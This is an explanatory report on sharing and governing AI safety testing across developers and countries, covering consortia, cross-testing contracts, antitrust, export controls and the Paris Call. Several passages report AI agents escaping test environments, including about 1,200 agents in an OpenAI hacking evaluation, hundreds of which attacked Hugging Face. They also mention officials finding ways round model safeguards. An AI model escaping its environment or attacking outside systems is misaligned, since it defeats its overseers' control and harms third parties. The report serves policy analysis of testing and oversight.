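# Sharing the work and securing the channels in multinational AI safety testing

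## What a shared testing effort is and which ones exist

AI safety testing means checking what an AI model can do and how it behaves before people rely on it or misuse it. Developers, the companies that train the models, do much of this testing, and government bodies and independent organisations do some. In a shared testing effort, two or more organisations divide the tests among themselves or pool the results. A shared effort with standing members and rules is called a consortium.

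Proposals for closer cooperation multiplied in September 2026. That month, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that models had got out of closed test environments, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's news summary. Few of the proposals have led to joint tests so far. Developers have published little about testing together. Government institutes have published more, but they work under different conditions, so their experience may not apply to competing companies.

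### What goes into an evaluation

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. To test how good a model is at hacking, for example, testers first need test material. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), a statement to a US House subcommittee, mentions two kinds. One is CyBench, a widely used set of tasks in which a model has to find and exploit security flaws on its own. The other is a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that the UK AI Security Institute developed.

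Testers then need access to the model. Ordinary customers send requests through an interface, with the developer's refusals and filters in place. A hacking score obtained this way reflects both the model's ability and the effect of those safeguards. Testers who want to measure ability alone therefore ask for safeguards-off access, in which some of the model's refusals or filters are removed. A few kinds of test require the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers guard them closely.

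Computing power matters because a model's answers vary from run to run, so a single attempt is weak evidence of what it can do. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the task at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, one attempt has a 5% chance of revealing the ability, and twenty attempts have about a 64% chance. A tester with a small computing budget can therefore miss an ability that a tester with a larger one would find in the same model.

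Staff are often the scarcest resource. Engineers write the software that lets the model run commands and use tools, and specialists judge whether a task resembles a real attack. A program can do the grading if success leaves something it can check, such as a secret string that the model could only have read by breaking in. An expert or a second model has to grade free-form answers, such as advice on growing a pathogen, and graders disagree.

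The last step is the report, which should give the settings, the number of attempts, the tools the model had, the score, and anything the testers had no time or permission to try. Without those details, a second organisation that gets a different score cannot tell whether the model or just the test was different. A result that others may need to act on, such as a way round a safeguard, is called a finding. Members of a shared effort can make in-kind contributions, which are staff time, computing, model access or test material supplied instead of money.

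### Why developers would share the work

The most obvious reason to share testing is to avoid duplicating work. Five developers who each want a hacking test may build five practice networks, although one good network could serve them all for far less than the cost of building five. Tests also have to be replaced with harder ones as models improve, because a test can't distinguish a model that gets everything right from a stronger one. Meserole told the subcommittee that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every CyBench task. In October 2026 Google reported that its Gemini 4 Argon had solved all 12 of its simulated attack scenarios, up from five for the previous generation, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026), a Japanese weekly review of AI news.

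Duplication has some advantages, though. Two teams that build their tests separately will make different mistakes, so agreement between them is better evidence than one shared test run twice. Test material that many people handle may also end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. These are reasons to share the expensive parts (practice networks, expert time) rather than have everyone rely on a single test.

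A developer that tests its own model has a commercial interest in the result, and even a scrupulous team will tend to look for the faults it had in mind during training. FORSMILE points out that Google's figures for Argon, for example, come from Google itself. Outside testers look for other faults. The best evidence of how much they add in practice would be cases in which an outside team found something the developer had missed.

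Another reason to share testing is that the expertise it requires is rare. Few people can judge whether a model's advice would really help someone make a biological weapon, and some of the knowledge needed for nuclear or military tests is secret, so only governments hold it. No developer is likely to employ all of these experts. Anthropic, for example, works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

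Once test results are shared, every member benefits from them whether or not it did much of the work. Members may therefore free ride, which means contributing less than they would if the benefit depended on contributing. This is the reason to ask whether the best-resourced members of any shared effort end up doing most of the work.

### Four arrangements

Cooperation on testing currently takes four forms, and they differ mainly in who gets to see whose models.

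An industry forum is an organisation that competing developers set up to work on matters where they prefer to cooperate. The main example is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members can share knowledge about risks and test methods without giving competitors access to their models.

Cross-testing requires much more trust, because developers run their own evaluations on their rivals' models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in a 2025 pilot with models that were already public. Fladgate reports that in September 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release. That would go further than the pilot, since an unreleased model is a trade secret and a bad result could delay its launch.

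An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Some now use other names, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An international network has connected several of these institutes since November 2024, and its members have run joint testing exercises. The institutes have no products to sell, so there is little commercial rivalry among them, but there is still rivalry between states. They also still need developers' consent to test the newest models. Many developers have separate voluntary channels with the US government, including CAISI, according to Meserole.

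Outside evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build, can serve several developers at once. METR, a non-profit research organisation, has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. This is sharing only in a loose sense, because each developer makes its own agreement with the evaluator and may never see another developer's results. But the developers draw on the same people and methods, and an evaluator that has seen several companies' models can compare them in a way no single developer can. More companies may allow outside testing, as ten have promised to permit some independent testing under the Paris Call, an international declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

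### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day. Meserole, the Forum's executive director, named the same six firms, all American, as its members in June 2026. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit with a policy against lobbying. Its stated mission is to bring leading developers together to advance the safety and security of frontier AI.

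Meserole says the Forum has set up a channel for information on threats, under a voluntary agreement that all its members have joined. He also says it has allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations and has developed practices and standards for managing risk. He does not mention a programme in which members test each other's models or test any model together, although he was presenting his own organisation to Congress and would have had every reason to do so. The funding is relevant to testing because several members may use an evaluation that the Forum paid for, but funding a test is a much smaller commitment than opening six companies' models to it.

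### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A more ambitious body has been under discussion since July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, called for a US-led organisation that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if needed. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that he based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Hassabis wrote that the organisation would need substantial funds for technical talent and "large-scale testing", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

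OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The article cited unnamed people with knowledge of the plan, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, said that her own outlet had not verified the details. Other outlets have repeated the body's name, functions and launch date, but these rest on The Information's sources alone.

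The functions under discussion appear in most detail in a Chinese summary of that report by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Authority would:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how developers are to carry out the safety promises they have already made voluntarily;
- certify audit organisations and individual auditors.

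Whether the Authority would also test models itself is undecided. CAISI already does some of this testing, but part of the working group doubts that it has the resources that testing frontier models now requires. 李 reports that some members want to add to CAISI's tests, but that nobody has settled how the two bodies would divide the work. If the Authority runs tests, it becomes a full consortium, which raises the questions of who supplies the computing and who sees the results. If it only writes standards, each developer continues to test its own models or hire someone to do it, but the results become easier to compare.

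Its scope is also undecided. The working group does not expect to include Meta or many developers of openly released models in the first round of assessments, although they could come under the standards later if their models proved capable enough. The Authority would set the benchmark for which models need assessment, and three leading developers would help decide who counts as frontier. This will not reassure Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere and had already accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

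The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA, and most firms that sell securities to the public must be FINRA members. The three companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and Stan notes that the Authority's enforcement powers remain unspecified. A body without compulsory membership or a regulator above it would resemble the Frontier Model Forum more than FINRA, unless its members bound themselves by contract.

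As of early December 2026, the Authority was still a plan. The three companies had not announced a launch, and claims that such a body was already operating were unconfirmed.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has meanwhile relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord provides for four layers of control at each company: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend), an internal team that checks whether the safeguards work, outside auditors, and an independent board committee that receives reports on problems and their fixes (Alaska Native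 News, *‘As Dangerous As It Is Absurd’*).

The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and set dates, according to the White House statement that CNA carried. The statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI.

- By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By the same day they are to announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
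- By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The companies agreed to hire an auditor, but the wording on the board committee is weaker. The auditor's date leaves only four weeks. The Standards Authority might one day certify auditors for this kind of work, but on its backers' timetable it may not exist by that date, so the companies will probably choose auditors before there is a common standard for judging them.

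### Which bodies test models together

By the strict test of whether organisations divide evaluations or pool the results, only the first two entries below have clearly done joint testing.

| Body or arrangement | What the participants do | Joint testing of models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Anthropic pilot, 2025 | Ran their own evaluations on each other's models | Yes |
| Network of government institutes | Run testing exercises together | Yes |
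| Outside evaluators such as METR | Test several developers' models under separate agreements | No, unless the developers agree to pool results |
| Frontier Model Forum | Share information, fund research and evaluations, develop standards | No known joint programme |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Plan to set standards and certify auditors | Undecided; no confirmed launch |
| White House Accord | Promise internal controls, audits and board review at each company | No |

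## Agreeing terms between competing developers

The 2025 pilot between OpenAI and Anthropic was a single exercise on public models. In 2026 the two companies reportedly discussed a contract that would have required both to do such testing. That contract is the closest thing on record to formal testing terms between rival developers, although neither company has published it or confirmed that it exists.

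### The agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly neared

Everything known about the contract comes from one article, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* (21 September 2026), which relied on one person with direct knowledge of the talks. *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives a full summary. Earlier that year, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for vulnerabilities and hidden dangers. Each company would have accessed the other's commercial models through the application programming interface (API) that ordinary customers use. The deal left out unreleased models, and each side promised not to keep the other's data. Neither company's spokespeople commented.

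Reports conflict on what happened next. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* both said the companies were still negotiating. Fladgate still described the talks as continuing on 27 October. But Ehsan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, published on an investment site, relayed a podcast's account that the deal had reached the contract stage and "was abandoned for unknown reasons". AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* said it was unclear whether the companies had finalised the agreement before OpenAI's security incidents.

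These accounts all seem to go back to the same article, so the three outlets that say "negotiating" are not independent sources. According to the original headline, the companies "neared" a deal. That wording fits poorly with talks still being under way in late September, but it doesn't show that any company withdrew. The companies probably discussed a contract in the first part of the year, but it is unknown whether they signed it, dropped it or are still working on it.

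### What the contract has to settle

The press accounts describe terms on two matters, which models are covered and what data is kept. Rivals would have to agree on at least six more. No such contract is public, so most of what follows is inference from how testing works.

The list of models determines how much a rival can learn. Ehsan points out that privileged access shows a competitor a model's abilities, safeguards and weak points. If the model is already on sale, any paying customer can learn much of this. An unreleased model would also reveal what its developer is about to launch. The reported deal avoided this problem, but it meant that testers would find faults only after the public could use the model. The list should also name exact versions. Otherwise the companies may argue over whether an update released halfway through the tests is covered, and a developer can say afterwards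 that it never sold the faulty version.

A tester looking for ways around a safeguard behaves much like an attacker, so the contract has to specify which tests it permits. Otherwise, the developer could treat the work as abuse and close the tester's account. The developer, in turn, needs testers to stay away from customers' data and the computer systems around the model.

Testing can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking evaluation on its own models when about 1,200 AI agents (copies of a model working on their own) escaped the test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's briefing *AI Pacing Agreements*. In cross-testing, one company would supply the model and the other would build the environment, so after a similar escape each could blame the other unless the contract said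 who pays.

The contract should name the people or roles at each company who may see the results, because a list of weaknesses in a rival's product is useful to sales teams as well as hackers. Otherwise, results can pass from the safety team to the people who plan products, which creates both a commercial and a competition-law problem. The list of readers can also be too short, for example if it leaves out the engineers who would have to repair the fault.

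The reported promise not to retain data would protect both sides. The tester receives the model's answers, and the developer receives the tester's questions on its servers. If the developer keeps those questions and trains on them, the test is spoiled for its next model. But a tester that has erased everything can't defend its result if the developer disputes it, or repeat the same test on the next version. The companies would need to agree on whether the test report itself counts as data, and how long the tester may keep its records while a dispute is open. One solution is to let a third party hold a sealed copy.

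Retention matters more because of distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. This can copy part of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost, and Ehsan notes that a tester with access to a model has what it needs to do this. The three leading American developers take the threat seriously enough to have reportedly joined forces against Chinese companies that copy their models, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). A ban on distillation lets a developer answer a rival's questions without also supplying it with training material. The ban is hard to word because a tester might want to use a rival's harmful answers to train a filter for its own product, which improves safety but is still training on the rival's outputs. It is also hard to enforce because a developer can rarely see what another company trained on, so the ban needs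 support from technical limits on access.

A right to reply lets the developer see a draft and correct mistakes. For example, a model may fail a hacking task because a tester forgot to connect a tool, and the developer's engineers may spot this within minutes. Without a right to reply, a competitor's testing mistake can be published as a fact about the developer's product. The reply also needs a deadline, because otherwise the developer can keep an accurate result in draft for months.

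The companies should agree on publication terms before anyone knows the results. Once the scores are in, the company that did worse has a reason to refuse publication, and the one that did better has a reason to advertise its good scores. If each company had a veto, the public would mostly see favourable results. Requiring them to publish everything immediately would also be dangerous, because attackers would learn a working method for getting round a safeguard before the developer had fixed the fault. The contract can set a date for publishing the general result and delay publication of the method until the fix is ready.

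Termination is the last of the eight terms. Each company will want the right to leave, for example if the other breaks the ban on distillation. But if a developer could leave at any time, it could quit as soon as it received a bad result. The usual remedy is to let some duties outlast the contract, which here would be confidentiality, deletion, and reporting faults that testers had already found.

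### Whether a rival's warning creates liability

Testing also produces documents, which may worry a company's lawyers more than any clause. Musk raised this point in connection with the testing among rivals that he proposed at a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September. He wanted it to cover xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he compared the current practice to students marking their own homework and said that his rivals had not agreed to his proposal. If a company released a model after a rival had raised the alarm, he said, "the liability in that case would be enormous".

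In Ehsan's scenario, a tester warns a developer in writing that its model will help users with some kind of attack. The developer releases the model anyway, someone carries out such an attack, and the victims sue. Their lawyers obtain the letter and no longer have to argue that the developer should have foreseen the danger, because the letter shows it had been warned. Ehsan concludes that voluntary cross-testing may be unstable, since the first company to join takes on the risk of such letters and those that stay out avoid it. He thinks only a rule that applied to every developer would remove this difference.

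However, a developer that stays out of joint testing could still be found negligent. In negligence cases, American courts generally consider what a careful company would have known and done, as well as what the defendant actually knew. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug companies supplied radios at the time. A developer that turned down a cheap and available safety test could face a similar argument. A court might not extend this reasoning to tests by a competitor, especially if the developer had run its own tests and hired an outside evaluator.

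Developers also receive written warnings from their own safety staff and from evaluators such as METR, and the White House accord will add external auditors. A letter from a rival therefore adds less risk than Ehsan's comparison implies, although a competitor has less reason than a paid auditor to phrase it gently.

The letter's effect on the developer's liability depends largely on how the developer responds. A file that contains the warning, an investigation and a repair helps the defence, and even a reasoned decision that the warning was mistaken is better than silence. The liability argument is therefore a stronger reason to insist on a right to reply than to refuse testing. However, concern about liability may lead lawyers to advise testers to put less in writing, and engineers who hear about a fault in a vague telephone call may be unable to reproduce it.

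None of this explains what became of the OpenAI–Anthropic talks. The account that says they ended gives no reason, and Ehsan names no one who links the outcome to liability.

### What rivals may tell each other

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rivals may agree on. In the United States the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts condemn some agreements outright, including price fixing and bare agreements to limit output, and judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

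A joint promise to slow AI development could count as a limit on output, and a good motive might not make it lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that it had to ban competitive bidding among its members because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Cross-testing is easier to defend, because each company can still decide alone when to release its models. A law-firm analysis, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, finds that US enforcers seem to accept joint testing under existing law if it is reasonably necessary for a legitimate aim, although the legality of each arrangement depends on its facts.

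What companies discuss also matters. Mondaq draws on a 2014 policy statement by the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. This reassurance applied to signs of an attack and defensive measures, but not to prices, costs or business plans. Mondaq makes similar distinctions for AI.

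| What rivals might exchange | Competition risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws and ways round a safeguard | Lower | Helps each company repair its product and reveals little about its plans |
| Reports of misuse, attacks and incidents | Lower | Resembles the cyber-threat sharing that the agencies accepted in 2014 |
| Scores that show what a model can do | Higher, above all for unreleased models | May reveal a coming product |
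| Release dates and spending on training | Higher | Lets rivals adjust their plans to one another |
| Prices, costs and customers | Higher | Can support price fixing |
| A joint decision to slow down | Highest | May itself be a limit on output |

Measuring dangerous abilities is one of the main purposes of a testing effort, but the scores can also be commercially sensitive. A high hacking score for an unreleased model is evidence of a danger, and a competitor could also learn from it how strong the next product will be. The reported deal left out unreleased models, which would have reduced both this problem and the risk to trade secrets.

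Companies planning a merger face a similar difficulty, since they have to examine each other's books while still competing. They often use a "clean team", a separate group of reviewers who have no part in setting prices or planning products. In cross-testing, such a team would run the tests and read the raw results. Outside lawyers could then check each report, remove hints about release dates or upcoming products, and pass on only what the engineers need to fix the problem. They could also set meeting agendas and stop any discussion that drifted towards timetables.

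These measures control the flow of information. They wouldn't legalize an agreement that was itself unlawful, such as a promise by both companies to hold back their next models. They are also easier for a large company to follow, because it can spare a few specialists from product work. At a small developer, the only person able to judge a hacking test may also be planning the next release.

### The dispute over a waiver

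In his 12 September essay calling for the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for legal relief. He wrote that the government need not take part in discussions between developers but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

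FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded three days later without naming Anthropic. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new regulation (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He feared that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption shielded the incumbents. Ferguson described this as his personal opinion, but he heads one of the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law. Aidan Gomez of Cohere similarly objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

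OpenAI agreed that developers should cooperate but saw no need for a waiver. Its global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said so on 15 September and cited the airline industry as a precedent for working together on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start.

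The two companies disagree less than it seems. Amodei wanted developers to coordinate the pace of development, the riskiest subject in the table, while Lehane was talking about working together on safety. Former officials made much the same distinction. According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The case for a waiver is therefore weak for testing alone. Developers might still want written reassurance before they exchange test results, but a waiver is only one way to get it.

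### What the government has offered so far

The agencies had already withdrawn one source of reassurance, their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentator's newsletter, they did so in December 2024 and began an inquiry into replacements in February 2026, but had issued none by about July.

On 17 September Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the government was considering whether to update the 2014 cyber statement to deal with AI. He offered to meet any leading developer with a concern and said none had asked (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). By 7 October AI companies had apparently come forward, but with a request that went well beyond testing. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026)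 reported that they had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

A testing effort could use a smaller procedure, the business review letter. Companies describe their plans, and the Justice Department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge those plans. *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026) reports that the department had recently revived these letters. A cross-testing contract would suit the procedure well because its clauses already specify who exchanges what.

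Many specialists prefer this route. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) collected anonymous answers from antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would help. One respondent wanted the agencies to answer requests for review letters promptly, and warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not say how many experts answered. It also asked them about slowing or coordinating releases, so their opposition to an exemption may not extend to a law limited to testing.

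Guidance also doesn't stop private lawsuits. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of customers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. Their evidence includes public statements by the other companies' leaders welcoming Amodei's essay. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The suit doesn't challenge joint testing, but it shows how quickly public expressions of agreement can become evidence of a conspiracy. Mondaq notes that agency guidance can persuade a court in such a case but can't bind it.

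Congress could give firmer protection. An existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, already requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, though Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial. In September Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, were proposing a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The exemption would cover many findings from a testing effort, but not release dates or the pace of development. Claims Journal, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, but said any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

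## Including members from several countries

A contract can set testing partners' obligations to each other, but it can't override the laws of the countries they work in. A group with members in several countries has to follow all of those laws, so the strictest one often limits what the members can share.

### Export controls

Export-control law lets a government license or forbid the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. American law also covers some transfers that never cross a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign employee who has no permanent right to live in the United States, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, called a "deemed export".

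On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to two new AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Earlier controls had focused on chips and tools, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer and did not try to sort users by nationality.

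An order like this would immediately stop a multinational testing team's work. It could also affect people who don't know they are using the model. National Law Review warns that companies may have to block indirect access, for example through internal software that automatically passes requests to a restricted model. The US government issued the order because officials had reportedly found ways round the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Finding such weaknesses is a tester's job, so a team that reports one to the US government could cause its own foreign members to lose access.

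Companies usually have lawyers classify each item in advance, apply for licences where needed, and restrict the rest to staff of permitted nationalities. Published information is largely exempt, so a test built from published research is easier to share across borders than one built from unpublished work. A testing contract could also name a substitute to run a member's test if that member loses access.

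### State secrets

Governments classify much of what they know about nuclear weapons and some of what they know about biological and chemical ones. Only people who have a security clearance and need the information may see it, and one government generally accepts another's clearances only if the two have an agreement. Canada and France announced one, a General Security of Information Agreement, in June 2026, according to the Canadian Prime Minister's Office (2026). These agreements bind governments, so a company normally needs its own government's approval to benefit from one.

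The usual solution is for the government to keep the secrets and give testers something less sensitive. Anthropic described an example in August 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, gave the company a list of warning signs that Anthropic's engineers were allowed to see, and they used it to build a filter for suspicious conversations. A foreign partner could learn how often such a filter makes mistakes, but it would have to trust the agency's judgment that the list covers the right dangers.

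### Personal data, court orders and regulators

Data-protection law matters when a test uses real people's words. Suppose a French developer wants to turn customers' conversations into test questions and send them to a partner in Singapore. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data outside the bloc, and the European Commission has not recognised Singapore's protection as adequate. The developer would normally have to sign the Commission's standard contract terms with its partner and check that they protect the data in practice, so it is usually simpler to invent the conversations.

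A court order also overrides a promise of confidentiality. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft challenged it, and the case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which lets US authorities demand data that an American provider controls, wherever it is stored. US authorities can therefore use a warrant to obtain a French tester's files from an American cloud service. Contracts usually require a company that receives such an order to warn its partners if the law allows. Some orders forbid the warning, so it is safer to encrypt the files and leave the key with their owner, or to delete files nobody needs.

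Some laws require companies to report without being asked. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models. Under the EU's code of practice, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A testing contract should therefore exempt legally required reports from its confidentiality clause and specify which member files them. Dangerous advice from a model in a closed test has harmed nobody, so it may not count as an incident, but an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face is much more likely to count.

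### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and developers signed.

The published lists of signatories differ. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). The list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits Sakana AI. A German news agency report, *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, lists those three countries as participants in the meeting but not as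 signatories. The Dutch list probably includes them by mistake, so six countries is the safer figure.

The text, which the Government of the Netherlands published in full, is firmer on some points than on others:

- **Independent testing.** Developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A company that already works with an outside evaluator may not have to change anything.
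- **Early warning.** The signatories commit to information sharing and early-warning systems in general terms. On the details, they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents, including between companies, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.
- **Publication.** The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The text doesn't define "non-sensitive".

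Developers also promised to have ways of shutting their models down, including during training, but they did not promise to test one another's models. The text contributes to shared testing through common methods and comparable results, and it gives the international network of government institutes a role in both.

The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion anyway. The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked effective means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French presidency's announcement, and BetaKit said it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

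The criticism is fair, because a signatory that never published a result would break a promise but face no penalty under the Call. The repository could still put some pressure on signatories, because outsiders could see which of them had contributed.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more legal force behind it than the Paris Call. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that break the Act. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused. Google's absence from the Paris Call therefore matters less than Meta's, at least for models sold in Europe.

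The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Besides testing these models themselves, developers must bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer searched early and found no suitable evaluator. After release, developers must also give some independent evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards.

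The code only encourages cooperation between developers. Its introductory principles recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure and mention agreements to exchange information about risks, but the code does not require any developer to open its models to a rival or pool results.

The code allows smaller firms simpler ways to comply, such as exemptions from some reporting. They can ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation, but they are not automatically excused from it. Most small developers fall outside the safety chapter anyway, because their models are not capable enough.

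### Chinese participation

There is no public record of a Chinese developer or government institute testing models jointly with American or European counterparts. China is not a member of the institutes' network, but it has signed broader declarations, including the February 2025 Paris AI summit statement (Canadian Prime Minister's Office, 2025). That statement is separate from the 2026 Call.

Western testers examine Chinese models. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and test them without the developer's help. CAISI used this approach to evaluate models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and published the results in September 2025. It is harder for Chinese testers to examine the leading American models, because those are closed. That same month, Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from its services, so such a company couldn't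 get even the ordinary customer access that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned to give each other.

Chinese law is another obstacle. Under rules from 2021, companies must report security flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A way round a chatbot's safeguards may not count as a security flaw, but a new software weakness that a model finds during a hacking test probably would.

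The US and China agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, and in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

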